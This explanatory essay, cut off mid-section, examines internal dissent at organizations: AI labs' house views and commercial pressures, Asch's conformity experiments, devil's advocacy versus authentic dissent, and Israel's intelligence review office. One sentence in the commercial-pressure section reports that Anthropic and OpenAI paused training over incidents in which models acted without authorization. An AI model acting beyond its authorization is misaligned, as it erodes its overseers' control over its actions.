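# How organizations preserve internal dissent, and whether AI labs can

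## House views, dissent and five practices for protecting disagreement

Internal dissent is disagreement with an organization's decisions or assumptions by people who work there. Armies, regulators and companies have tried to protect it, because a group whose members always agree tends to miss mistakes they share. Some appoint a person to argue the other side, some collect anonymous estimates, and some give employees a formal way to tell their superiors that a policy is wrong. The same problem has come up at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT). Their staff have to judge how dangerous a new model is, often before outsiders can examine it, while working for the company that wants to sell it.

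A house view is the set of assumptions about risk and strategy that an organization acts on and expects its staff to work from. It may be unwritten, and it may well be correct. It is a house view because people start from it when they reason about other things, so only people who question it have to explain themselves.

### The argument for getting there first

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described one such view. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks of AI well but are "locked in a race to get there first". He said they believe that no rival will act as responsibly as they will, so their own company has the best chance of working out how to build extremely powerful AI safely.

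Coxon is a critic, and critics' summaries can be unfair, but Anthropic has published a similar argument. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company explained that it was founded on the belief that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and without confidence that things would go well. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, describes the strategy as a "calculated bet". Anthropic argues there that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave that position to developers who care less about safety. This version is more modest than Coxon's because it is conditional and refers to careful labs in the plural, without claiming that one of them must win.

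The bet is sound only if powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, developers differ enough in their care for it to matter who leads, and Anthropic is one of the careful ones. A careful company must also do more good at the frontier than it does harm by speeding up the race. An employee could reject just one of these premises and reach a different conclusion about what the company should do.

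Anthropic's house view includes fear of AI, so an employee who warns of extinction is agreeing with colleagues, not dissenting. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work (research on making AI systems do what people intend), responded to Coxon by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reported. An employee who concludes from the same danger that Anthropic should stop building frontier models does disagree with the house view.

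### How agreement forms without orders

Organizations can develop a house view without instructing staff to hold it, partly through hiring. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and that it has long pitched itself as the more safety-minded lab. People who think the whole strategy is mistaken are less likely to apply there. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth made a related point about governments in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Schlitz. She said American presidents appoint cabinets that look diverse but choose the members for loyalty and similar ideology.

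Deference produces more of the agreement. A new employee with doubts will notice that more experienced colleagues, who may also have access to unreleased models, have accepted the strategy. Giving weight to their judgment is often sensible. But if most staff reason this way, a hundred people may agree when only a handful have judged the strategy independently.

Other people keep their doubts to themselves to protect their standing. Their silence looks like agreement, so the next person with doubts appears to have less support than they do.

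Finally, employees of AI labs usually own shares or options in the company, so they grow richer if its plans go ahead. Even honest people may look less hard for flaws in an argument that favors them. It is difficult to say how much this matters, because many of the same people believed in the strategy before they owned any stock.

### Asch's line experiments

The classic evidence on deference and silence comes from experiments in the 1950s. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch described seating seven to nine male college students in a classroom and asking each in turn to say aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one were working for Asch. The remaining student did not know this and heard nearly everyone else answer first. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer, which was off by between three quarters of an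 inch and an inch and three quarters.

People judging the lines alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. Against the unanimous group, the 123 subjects went along with the wrong answer in 36.8 percent of their choices. About a quarter never did, while some did almost every time. Subjects erred 3.6 percent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 percent against two and 31.8 percent against three, but even 15 opponents had no greater effect than three.

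When one other person in the room answered correctly, subjects made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. Dissenters who answered incorrectly also reduced errors. In one variation, Asch had a dissenter choose a line that was further from the correct answer than the majority's choice, and the subjects' error rate still fell to 9 percent. When the dissenter's answer lay between the majority's and the correct one, the majority's effect fell by about a third.

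Losing an ally undid much of this. In one version, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. During those six rounds, 18 of 27 subjects stayed completely independent. After the partner switched, the subjects' errors rose to roughly the level of people who had faced a unanimous group throughout. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

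Asch also interviewed the subjects. Some who yielded had quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right", which is deference. Others took their disagreement as a sign that something was wrong with them and tried to hide it. All who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason to be cautious when employees say that group pressure does not affect them.

Subjects also made fewer errors when they could hide their answers from the group. In another variation, reported in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) had 14 subjects write their answers down while the majority still spoke aloud. Errors fell to 12.5 percent, about a third of the usual rate. Some may have remained because the privacy was incomplete. All but one of the subjects assumed that the experimenter would compare their written answers with the group's.

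Later experiments have replicated the basic result. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 202 students in Bern and found an error rate of 33 percent. They cite an average of 25 percent across 44 earlier strict replications. They also asked about Swiss politics, for instance whether trade unions should have more power. On average, the share of subjects who answered yes was 38 percentage points higher when the rest of the group said yes than when it said no.

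These numbers support only limited conclusions. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present their classic studies, stresses that roughly 68 percent of answers in the rounds with a wrong majority were independent. AI labs also differ greatly from Asch's experiment, where anyone could see which line was longer. Nobody at a lab can see whether a model will behave well a year from now, so following a better-informed colleague is often reasonable. Lab staff also have promotions to lose, which Asch's subjects did not. Franzen and Mader tested subjects who didn't know the rest of their group, and they leave open whether pressure is stronger among people who know each other or whether friends find it easier to disagree.

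Paying people for accuracy can reduce conformity or increase it. Franzen and Mader paid some subjects one Swiss franc for each correct answer, which lowered the error rate from 33 to 25 percent. They also describe an experiment with 90 participants by Robert Baron and colleagues, in which a $20 prize for accuracy roughly halved conformity on easy tasks but increased it on hard ones. Both experiments rewarded people for being right, whereas a shareholder in an AI lab gains when the company's value rises. The questions at a lab are also mostly hard.

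### Disagreeing, reporting and leaving

Dissent is disagreement with a policy or a judgment, which is different from reporting that someone has broken the rules. Suppose a lab's policy allows it to release a model once the model has passed a certain safety test. An engineer who discovers that a team skipped the test can report a breach, and an investigator can establish whether it happened. An engineer who thinks the test is too weak disagrees with the policy itself. That engineer may not be accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and managers can ignore the objection without breaking any rule. A company can therefore have a good reporting channel (a formal route for reporting suspected breaches of law or company policy) but no dissent channel (a formal route for disagreement that someone has a duty to answer).

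Leaving is a third course, and people take it for either reason or for neither. The press often confuses the three. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls Coxon a whistleblower in its headline, although he told the outlet that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He objected to the race itself. A resignation can draw public attention to a disagreement, but the dissenters who stay lose a potential ally. Some employees object publicly and stay. Nolan reported that in July 2026 more than 1,300 people at frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

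Each of these courses carries a risk of retaliation, meaning punishment for raising a concern or disagreeing. Someone who has already left cannot be dismissed but could still lose money or future work.

### The five practices

Organizations have tried many ways of making disagreement easier. Five recur often enough to compare.

| Practice | What it asks people to do | Is the dissenter identifiable? | Who must respond? |
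|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | One person or office argues against the favored option because that is the assignment | Yes, but others can treat the argument as part of the role | The group or leader making the decision, often with no duty beyond listening |
| Premortem | A team assumes that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why | Usually, once members share their reasons, though everyone has had to supply some | The people in charge of the plan |
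| Internal poll | Staff give separate estimates, in a survey or a betting market, before anyone combines them | No, if the poll is truly anonymous | Nobody, unless the organization adds such a duty |
| Red team | A group looks for faults in a plan, an argument or a system | Yes, at least as a team | The owners of whatever the team examined |
| Dissent channel | An employee puts a disagreement with a policy or judgment into a formal route | Usually, at least to those who run the channel | A designated official, who owes an answer |

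Asch's results give some reason to expect each of these to help. An internal poll resembles the written answers, since nobody has to contradict colleagues openly. A devil's advocate or a red team breaks the majority's unanimity. But Asch's subjects thought the dissenters were sincere, even though they were often acting on instructions, whereas in a real meeting everyone knows who the devil's advocate is. Dissent is authentic when the dissenter holds the view, and contrived when someone is assigned to argue a view they may not hold. Nemeth argues that playing devil's advocate stimulates other people's thinking much less than real dissent does.

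The last column of the table matters as much as the others. A poll can show that a third of the staff think a model is too dangerous to release, and managers may still do nothing about it. A dissent channel obliges someone to reply, but the employee has to come forward first, and in many organizations that is harder to arrange than a reply.

### Commercial pressure

Disagreement is harder when acting on it would lose the organization money or time than when it concerns a distant or minor decision. Commercial pressures are the forces that create these losses, and at an AI lab the main ones are release dates, investors, staff equity and rivals.

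Managers have time to deal with a worrying test result a year before launch, but a week before launch, dealing with it means postponing revenue and publicity. The labs work on several models at once, so they seldom have a period without a release approaching. In September 2026, Nolan reported, Anthropic and OpenAI had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models acted without authorization, and both were also said to be working on more powerful models.

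Investors became a larger consideration for Anthropic in November 2026, when it sold shares to the public in an $81 billion offering, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must therefore balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect most of the board, and the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements protect managers who want to turn down profit for safety, but do not require managers to do so.

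Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

Staff also stand to gain financially from the offering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplied the shares behind employees' options and stock units by the offering price of $83. The $232.5 billion total averages about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, before tax and the cost of exercising options. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gave nearly the same total. Individual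 holdings vary widely. At least 400 early hires were set to hold $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, while Coxon told Axios that new employees' stock does not vest until they have worked there for six months. The seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which weakens their financial motive but not that of other staff.

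Rivals are the most awkward of the four because they are also part of the house view. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with each other and with Chinese companies. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow the pace of development on its own. A sincere believer in the calculated bet and an executive who cared only about revenue would often both recommend keeping up. Coxon told Axios that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps to justify pushing ahead. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the reasoning comes from belief and how much from self-interest, and the people doing the reasoning may not know either.

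### Four levels of evidence

Claims that a practice "works" can mean quite different things. The evidence for them falls into four levels:

1. The practice changes what people think of. They list more objections, or consider an option that they would have missed.
2. It improves a group's judgment. Groups that use it reach more accurate answers than similar groups that do not.
3. It changes a real decision. An organization delays, amends or drops something because of it.
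4. It continues when it becomes costly. The organization keeps the practice, and keeps acting on the results, when that means losing money or time.

Researchers can test the first two in a laboratory, with random assignment and a known right answer, as Asch did for individuals. More objections do not guarantee better judgment, since a team can think of twenty new reasons for failure and give weight to the wrong ones. Studies of real decisions involve genuine stakes but rarely have a comparison group, and managers may credit a red team with a change they had already planned. Even when a red team does change a decision, the new decision can be worse.

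The fourth level depends on how a lab behaves under commercial pressure. An annual anonymous survey is little evidence of this if the answers have never delayed or blocked a release. Huamani quotes Anthropic as saying that it is acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Evidence for such a promise would be a release that the company held back because its own staff objected, even though a rival was about to launch.

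## Assigned devil's advocates compared with real dissenters

A single dissenter can weaken a majority's influence, as in Asch's experiments, so appointing someone to disagree seems an easy remedy for groups that agree too readily. The Catholic Church adopted a version of this in 1587, when it began having a devil's advocate argue against each candidate for sainthood. Nemeth tells the story in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), an account of her research for general readers. The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983. It later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint, but decided after hearing him that his argument was irrelevant.

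The old devil's advocates argued because it was their job, while Hitchens believed what he said. Psychologists have tested whether that difference matters to listeners in a series of experiments.

### The compensation case

Nemeth began her first experiment on the question in 1998, with three graduate students at Berkeley. Participants sat in groups of four at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for "pain and suffering" in a personal injury case, choosing from eight ranges that rose in steps of $75,000, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Pretests had shown that people would favor a low figure, and every participant chose less than $150,000.

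The messages that participants then read on their screens did not come from the other people at the table. The researchers had written them all in advance. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two of the other three members agreed with them. Only the position of the remaining member, person B, varied:

- With no dissent, B also wanted low compensation.
- With authentic dissent, B argued for high compensation and presented this as a sincere opinion.
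- With a devil's advocate, B made exactly the same argument for high compensation, but participants knew that the experimenter had asked B to play the role.

B said the same words in both kinds of dissent, so any difference in the effect had to come from what participants believed about B's reasons for speaking. The "authentic" B was also following a script, so "authentic" describes what participants believed. This design isolates the effect of that belief, but it leaves out other advantages that real dissenters may have, such as knowing their case better than a stand-in would.

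Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these and recorded whether each was the participant's own or a paraphrase of something they had read, and whether it supported the participant's position or considered both sides. People who had faced a sincere dissenter generally produced the most thoughts of their own and gave balanced attention to the two sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts supporting the position they already held.

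Nemeth concludes in Spirituality & Health that devil's advocacy appears to do the reverse of what its users want. She bases this on a comparison with authentic dissent, which isn't quite enough. To show that an advocate makes people more one-sided, she would need to compare the groups that had an advocate with the groups that had no dissent. Her account omits how those two differed, the number of participants, and the size of the effects. The outcome measured was what people thought about, the lowest of the four levels of evidence, and nobody checked whether the balanced thinkers would have set a fairer award.

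### An advocate who believes the argument

Participants may have discounted the devil's advocate only because they could not tell what B really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by varying what the group knew about the advocate's own position. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again by computer, and an accomplice typed the same dissenting comments every time. In one condition she was an ordinary member who disagreed. In the other three, the experimenter asked her to act as devil's advocate, and the rest of the group either did not know her real opinion, knew that she privately agreed with the majority, or knew that she already believed what she was about to argue.

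Participants then listed as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the ordinary dissenter came up with more solutions than those who had faced a devil's advocate, and did better on a measure that combined number and quality. The kind of devil's advocate made no difference. Nemeth writes that almost everyone had expected the advocate's real opinion to matter.

The most informative comparison is between the ordinary dissenter and the advocate who believed her own argument. In both cases the group knew she held the view and read the same words from her. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to argue, and that request removed the benefit. A manager who tries to welcome a skeptic could have the same effect. Suppose one engineer thinks a product is unsafe, and the manager opens the meeting by asking her to "play devil's advocate for us".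 The manager may mean to give her permission to speak, but has also given everyone else a reason to treat her objection as an exercise.

Somebody argued against the majority in every condition Nemeth describes for this experiment. The results therefore rank ways of dissenting but do not show whether an assigned advocate is better or worse than no dissenter.

### The bolstering explanation

Nemeth and colleagues call the reaction to the devil's advocate in the compensation case "cognitive bolstering". People who hear the assigned argument look for reasons why they were already right, which leaves them better able to defend their original view.

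Nemeth gives two reasons why a role might have this effect. Someone playing a part doesn't show the courage and conviction that a sincere dissenter does. People also deal with role-players differently, because no one can persuade them to change their position.

The point about conviction makes sense if listeners treat dissent as evidence. When a colleague risks unpopularity by saying that a plan will fail, the others learn the argument and also that an informed person found it convincing enough to take that risk. If the colleague persists under pressure, the others may start to wonder what they have missed. A devil's advocate is supposed to persist, so listeners learn nothing from the persistence. They can answer each objection as they would in a debating contest, and practice at answering objections tends to make people surer of themselves.

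This explanation fits the advocate whose opinion was unknown and the one who privately agreed with the majority, but it fits less well the advocate whom everyone knew to be sincere. Nemeth answers that people still knew this advocate was playing a role. That may be right, but the experiments measured people's thoughts and solutions without testing either of Nemeth's reasons separately. They are therefore better evidence that people bolstered their views than of why they did so.

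### Hidden profiles

To test whether dissent also improves decisions, researchers need a problem with a right answer that groups can find but usually miss. The standard design is the hidden profile, in which the facts together favor one option, but each member sees only some of them, and those favor a different option.

Suppose three managers are choosing between plans A and B, and every point in favor of a plan counts equally. All three know the same four points for A. Each also knows two points for B that nobody else knows.

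| | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| Known to all three managers | 4 | 0 |
| Known only to the first manager | 0 | 2 |
| Known only to the second manager | 0 | 2 |
| Known only to the third manager | 0 | 2 |
| What each manager sees before the meeting | 4 | 2 |
| What the group knows altogether | 4 | 6 |

Each manager arrives knowing four points for A and two for B, although the group as a whole has six points for B and four for A. If they begin by comparing preferences, they will find that they all prefer A and choose it.

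Talking may not help them either. If each manager mentions a random 40 percent of the points they know, each will hear on average 1.6 of the four points for B that the others hold. With their own two, that makes 3.6, still fewer than the four for A. A also dominates the conversation, because all three managers can bring up each point in its favor. Any given point for A has a 78 percent chance of coming up, compared with 40 percent for a point for B. If everyone mentions 60 percent of what they know, each manager will have on average 4.4 points for B, the better plan, which is more than the four for A.

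Real discussions are usually more lopsided than this, because people prefer to mention facts that support their own choice. All three managers favor A, so each has some reason to keep quiet about B. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reviews the evidence for these effects. It reports that when Garold Stasser and William Titus first tested such a problem in 1985, 83 percent of groups chose the best option if every member had all the information, but only 18 percent did if it was scattered among them. Groups that started with two opposing factions found the answer 12 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for groups that started in agreement, although Stasser and Titus had expected initial disagreement to help.

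### Choosing a pilot

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspected that disagreement had not been tested fairly, and designed an experiment that let them control it more closely. They asked students in groups of three to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. In the full information, candidate C had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while A, B and D each had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student received only part of that information, in which A, B and D each had four strengths and two weaknesses, and C had three strengths and three weaknesses.

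The students studied their sheets, handed them back and privately wrote down whom they preferred. The researchers then formed groups based on these choices. Nobody had to act a part, so the disagreement in the mixed groups was real. The researchers lost 14 groups to faulty videotapes and analyzed the remaining 135.

| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
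| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7 percent) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26 percent) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62 percent) |
| All members had the full information | 19 of 19 (100 percent) |

In some groups, every member began with a wrong answer. These groups had no more information than the unanimous ones, but they found the right answer more often because their members were wrong in different ways. It didn't matter whether the split was two against one or all three members preferred different candidates.

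The videotapes help explain why. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 percent of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for groups that agreed. One unanimous group compared preferences and made its choice without mentioning any facts about the candidates. The statistical analysis suggests that disagreement worked mainly by making people discuss more, which brought out more information about candidate C. Disagreeing groups were also somewhat more even-handed, but this mattered less.

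Nearly three quarters of the groups that disagreed without a correct member still chose badly, and the difference between them and the unanimous groups only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044). The 62 percent figure is also hard to interpret because the researchers could not randomly assign students to favor candidate C, and those who did may have been better at the task in other ways. Klocke (2007) also found that disagreement improved decisions on a hidden-profile problem when groups had no other help. In those groups, though, disagreement made people more inclined to share facts that suited their own preference, and the benefit seemed to come from how individuals evaluated information.

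### Real and assigned dissent together

The pilot experiment had no devil's advocate, but some of the same researchers had already compared the two kinds of dissent directly in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organizations into groups of three. Some groups agreed on the best option, and others split two to one. The researchers had some groups of each kind use devil's advocacy, so that groups had real dissent, contrived dissent, both or neither.

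The study measured how much each group sought information that favored the option it already preferred. Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy did. The researchers identified confidence as an important link between disagreement and bias, which makes sense because a group that is sure of its choice has little reason to look for problems with it. The participants' jobs in real organizations make the findings more valuable, but a less biased search does not necessarily lead to a better decision.

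*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) used a similar design to study when groups stick with a failing course or put even more into it. Participants first stated individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers used the answers to form groups that agreed or disagreed, and assigned a devil's advocate in some of them. Over several rounds of decisions, escalation fell in the groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

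Devil's advocacy did better here than Nemeth's experiments would suggest. One possible reason is that the procedure forces a group to spend time on objections, which helps a minority that already has objections but might otherwise give up. In a group where everyone already agrees, the advocate has no such ally. Cutting back is not always wise, since a project that has lost money can still be worth finishing.

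### The case for devil's advocacy

Management researchers had studied devil's advocacy long before Nemeth's experiments, and their conclusions were mostly favorable. Charles Schwenk statistically combined earlier studies in a 1990 meta-analysis. He found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003).

Much of this work compares devil's advocacy with consensus, in which a group talks until it agrees, and with dialectical inquiry, in which someone criticizes the proposal and puts forward a rival one. In a 1986 comparison, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that both kinds of structured argument led to better recommendations than consensus did. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, looked for the reason.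 Groups that used either kind of argument produced better recommendations than their average member had produced alone, but consensus groups did not, so they were apparently wasting some of their members' ability.

*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* reports that devil's advocacy groups considered more alternatives and chose better recommendations than groups that used dialectical inquiry or an "expert-based" approach. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation that evaluated 12 techniques for intelligence analysts, found moderate to strong evidence that devil's advocacy is effective, based partly on a systematic review of earlier research.

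Roberto (2012) describes an experiment conducted with Brian Waddell and Sukki Yoon that used a hidden profile, a task that a group can solve only by combining information held by different members. The task was to identify the culprit in a murder mystery devised by Stasser. In some groups, the researchers asked one member to play devil's advocate. *Uncovering hidden profiles*, the resulting paper, reports that these groups made better decisions than groups that discussed the case freely. They also had more personal friction (affective conflict), which, according to the paper, could make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may shrink when the right answer is better hidden.

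### Comparison groups and outcomes

The two bodies of research look contradictory, but they mostly compare different things.

| Research | What it compared | What it measured | What did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemeth and colleagues | A devil's advocate and a sincere dissenter using the same words | Number and quality of people's solutions | The sincere dissenter |
| *Productive conflict in group decision making* | Real disagreement and devil's advocacy | Bias in the search for information | Real disagreement |
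| Greitemeyer and colleagues | Real disagreement and devil's advocacy, separately and together | Escalation of commitment | The two together |
| Schweiger and Sandberg | Groups and their own average member, under three procedures | Quality of recommendations and assumptions | Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry |
| *Uncovering hidden profiles* | Devil's advocacy and free discussion | Quality of the decision | Devil's advocacy |

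Nemeth found that assigned advocates were not as good as real dissenters, while the management researchers found that they were usually better than ordinary discussion. Together, these results suggest that real dissent probably works best, followed by assigned dissent and then easy agreement, though the ranking combines experiments that used different tasks. Many groups made better decisions with an assigned advocate, which would be hard to explain if advocates always made people more closed-minded.

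The advocates in these experiments also had different jobs. Nemeth's argued for one fixed position that the others had already rejected, while Roberto's were told to question assumptions, probe people's reasoning and encourage them to think differently. The second job seems better suited to a hidden profile, because a question such as "what else do we know about this suspect?" can bring out a clue that the advocate has never heard of. People can answer that question without believing that the advocate is sincere.

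Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that devil's advocacy also gives the discussion a structure, and that this structure, rather than the dissent, could account for some of the improvement. A group that has to set out its proposal, hear criticism and reply will probably do better than one that talks without a set format, whoever supplies the criticism.

An organization rarely gets to choose between a sincere dissenter and an assigned one. When everyone in the room agrees, an assigned advocate may be the best it can do, but it has some control over who is in the room. The German researchers formed groups with real disagreement by asking people for their views privately before any discussion, then seating together people who had answered differently. A company could do the same when it sets up a committee, as long as someone on the staff disagrees. In her interview with Schlitz, Nemeth suggests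 a practice from an investment firm, whose staff spend several days writing out why a decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. She calls this "about as close as you could get" to having an actual dissenter. This is an anecdote from one firm, but it fits the bolstering explanation, because people who are building the opposing case can't spend that time rebutting it.

### From the laboratory to a company

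Hidden profiles resemble the way knowledge is divided in real companies. At an AI lab, the people who test a model for dangerous abilities, those who guard it against theft and those who talk to customers each know things the others don't, and a release decision should draw on all of it. In other ways the experiments are artificial. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their groups that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member had unique information, which is more help than a real committee gets. Their students risked nothing by disagreeing and could win a voucher for a music CD. Most importantly, members of an experimental group can part after an hour or two, while a dissenter at work has to keep working with the same colleagues.

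Field studies give a more mixed picture of real dissent. Carsten De Dreu and Michael West found in 2001 that work teams with more minority dissent introduced more innovations, but only if their members took a large part in the team's decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues caution that such studies rely on people's ratings of past events, and that people who believe disagreement is healthy may remember more of it in teams that did well. A 2015 Stanford Graduate School of Business article reports that researchers who studied 120 student teams and 41 established work teams concluded that conflict is more constructive when only one person or a small minority perceives it and raises it without confrontation. The article calls this person a "devil's advocate", although nobody had assigned the role and the person really did see a problem.

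The least encouraging evidence comes from research on senior managers. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* combined data from 78 articles on their disagreements over fundamental strategy and found negative effects. According to a summary by Rice Business, the business school of Rice University, this dissent was associated with worse decisions and weaker company performance, partly because it damaged relationships between the managers. Poor performance may also cause some of the dissent, since executives of a struggling company have more to argue about. The finding still deserves weight because De Dreu and Weingart also concluded that the benefits of early disagreement disappear quickly as conflict intensifies, and the groups in most experiments break up before that can happen.

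The murder mystery experiment suggests that assigning someone to disagree doesn't entirely avoid this problem, since personal friction rose there too, even though colleagues could attribute the criticism to the role. Experiments lasting about an hour also don't show whether colleagues would learn to respect or ignore a permanent devil's advocate office, such as the one in Israeli military intelligence.

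More recent research has not settled these questions. In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues (2020) asked groups of four students to write a joint statement on a difficult political topic, with 12 groups in each condition. They scored each statement on a seven-level scale for how well the group recognized different perspectives and related them to one another. Real disagreement helped groups recognize more perspectives, but relating them also required members to join the discussion one by one, with the group summing up where it stood before each arrival. The researchers also write that faked dissent generally doesn't bring the benefits of true dissent because people don't take it seriously. However, they cite Nemeth's 2001 experiments for this, and their own experiment had no devil's advocate.

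*Minority Influence* (Prislin, 2022) criticizes the field for mostly studying how people think when they hear a minority's views, even though researchers first became interested in minorities because small, active groups sometimes change whole societies. The experiments on devil's advocacy have a similar gap, since none of their groups had a budget or release date to protect.

Requiring people to use such techniques does not guarantee that they will. A 2004 law requires American intelligence analysts to use structured methods of this kind, but in a survey of 80 analysts at one agency, reported in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a third said they never did. The survey found no significant relation between how rushed analysts were and whether they used the techniques. Analysts were more likely to use them if they had received training in analysis or thought the techniques were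 valuable.

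## Israeli military intelligence's devil's advocate office

Israel's Directorate of Military Intelligence, known as Aman, has employed people to argue against its own analysts for about fifty years, whereas a devil's advocate in most experiments plays the part for an hour or so. Aman belongs to the army but also writes the main intelligence assessment for the prime minister and cabinet, so errors in its assessments can lead to errors in national policy. Such errors exposed Israel to surprise attacks in 1973 and 2023. Aman set up the devil's advocate office after the 1973 attack, but the office did not prevent the one in 2023.

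### The failure of 1973

Before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, Aman's leaders believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could neutralize Israel's air force. Uri Bar-Joseph, in *Between Two Failures*, a comparison of 1973 and 2023, recounts that Egypt's president told his generals in October 1972 that he would fight without waiting for more weapons. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, obtained a record of the meeting, but the head of Aman, Eli Zeira, and its chief Egypt analyst, Yona Bandman, did not change their view. They explained the Egyptian build-up along the Suez Canal as an exercise and attributed signs that did not fit an exercise to Egyptian fear of an Israeli attack.

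According to Bar-Joseph, several Aman branch heads and the commander of the main eavesdropping unit thought war was coming. Albert Sudai, who worked under Bandman, said so in every forum for a week. But Zeira told ministers flatly that war was not in prospect and did not mention the disagreement.

The government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the chief justice. Its findings included that Israel had underestimated its enemies, missed warning signs and left its forces unprepared (Center for Israel Education, 2025). The commission also objected to relying on Aman's research division alone. It wanted the Mossad, the foreign ministry and the army's regional commands to write their own assessments, as Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the division, explains in *The “Perfect Storm” That Led to the Intelligence Failure of 7 October*.

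Aman itself created the devil's advocate office, an idea that The Cipher Brief credits to the commission. It also introduced the "different opinion" memo, which any analyst can use to dispute the official assessment. The memo was a response to the case of a lieutenant in Southern Command whose superiors had ignored his warnings before the war.

### How the office works

The office is formally a review department, but Israelis know it as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite is more likely. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) gives the fullest short description in English. Kuperwasser ran the research division for five years until 2006, so the office was criticizing his own staff.

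Kuperwasser describes the office's members as experienced officers who think unconventionally and have the analysts' respect. They criticize the research division's assessments and write papers arguing the opposite. They also examine sudden changes for the worse that the rest of the defense establishment thinks unlikely. Their memos go directly to the head of Aman and to all major decision-makers. Kuperwasser writes that readers give the memos strong consideration, but he doesn't mention any duty to answer them.

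In *The Devil's Advocate* (2023), a sympathetic history of the office, Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza admit that many people, including heads of research, have doubted its value. Kobi Michael's review of the book, *Intelligence Supervision* (INSS, 2024), summarizes the reasons. The office is tiny compared with the organization it criticizes, so its staff lack the time, though not the security clearance, to go through all the material, and they cannot specialize as the analysts do. They may also miss what people said in meetings, which makes their criticism easy to dismiss as uninformed.

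The office's influence has varied with how much the head of Aman trusted whoever ran it. Tamir Hayman turned it into a civilian body when he was head of Aman. Its work strains relations with the analysts, and the book recommends more dialogue with them. That would probably reduce the friction, but it could also soften the office's criticism.

### The warnings of September 2023

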